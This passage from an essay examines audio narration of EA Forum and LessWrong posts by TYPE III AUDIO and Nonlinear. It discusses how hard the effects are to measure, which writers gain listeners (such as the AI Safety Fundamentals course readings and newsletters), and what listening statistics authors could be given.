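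The effect of audio can't be determined from overall forum usage. *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) reports that the EA Forum's usage had been falling since early 2023. Over the same period, the forum went from narrating a few posts to narrating all of them. LessWrong used the same narration company and had its busiest year in 2025. Listening was also too small a part of total usage to explain either trend. Lightcone Infrastructure attributes LessWrong's 2023 peak largely to ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky, and part of the later decline to the collapse of FTX.

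The karma thresholds would allow a better test. If the smaller feed brings people back to the website, posts just above 125 karma should get more visits and comments in the following weeks than posts just below. This would miss people who only listen, but it would compare similar posts. Neither forum appears to have published such a comparison.

### Whose writing gains reach

More writing is now available in audio. Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, lists 165 episodes from 2025 in the EA Forum's smaller feed alone. That count doesn't show whether the posts' writers gained many listeners, and the best guide to that is the 2023 figures.

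Reach seems to depend heavily on already having an audience. Hartree wrote in TYPE III AUDIO's review that getting narrations to listeners had become the main bottleneck, and that the company's main solution was to work with clients who had large audiences. This was sensible for a company that wanted its work heard, but it meant that the biggest gains went to organisations that were already good at reaching people.

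The AI Safety Fundamentals readings did better than expected for similar reasons. The course had a large and committed group of students, and its podcast ranked first in searches for "AI Safety" on Apple Podcasts and Spotify. Its roughly 80 readings averaged 25 hours of listening each within three months. The EA Forum's narrations averaged less than three hours each, although audio for many of the older posts had only been available since August.

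Hartree guessed that an hour of listening to the course was worth more than an hour of anything else the company narrated. One group of 350 governance students included 60 mid-career policy professionals, some of whom later worked on the British government's AI taskforce. This addresses the weakness in Nonlinear's example, since people who sign up for a course on AI governance are much more likely than a random podcast subscriber to be able to use a report on it. But the students also had the readings in text, so it is unclear how much the audio added.

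On the forums, posts that are already popular gain most, because the feeds bring them to people who never visit the site. For other posts, the player is convenient for people who have already opened the page but doesn't bring anyone new to it. In 2023 a member of the narration team expected that if the company ever narrated all of LessWrong, a small number of posts would get most of the listening time.

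Writers of continuous prose have an advantage over people whose work depends on notation. In December 2024, LessWrong's larger feed included a research post with 449 uses of LaTeX. Its narration opened with the usual warning, and some subscribers probably stopped listening at that point.

Regular newsletters suit podcasts well, and listeners wanted them from the beginning. One asked Nonlinear for four newsletters on AI governance, including Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, which later became a client of TYPE III AUDIO. Weekly newsletters may have an advantage because they give subscribers a reason to keep the feed, while a single essay, however good, has one chance to be noticed. No public listening figures compare newsletters with other writing.

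One writer can also gain listeners at another's expense, because people have limited time to listen. In its review of late 2022, TYPE III AUDIO worried that promoting one client's narrations might lead people to listen to those when something else would have been much better for them. It planned a website, the TYPE III LIBRARY, to help people find the best thing to listen to next, with playlists chosen by experts and listeners. By October 2023 Hartree had tested an early version but saw no strong evidence that people wanted it.

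One LessWrong author asked Nonlinear to publish its listening statistics, explaining that it helps to know how much attention different posts get and that audio might become a major way for people to find them. TYPE III AUDIO already has most of what it would need to give authors figures for plays on web pages. Its player attaches the title, the author (if known) and the page's address to each report it sends, and the company uses the data to prepare usage reports for its clients. Podcast download counts would have to come from the hosting service, and authors would need to see them separately from plays, since a download is much weaker evidence of listening than a completed play. It is unclear whether either forum gives its authors any of these numbers.
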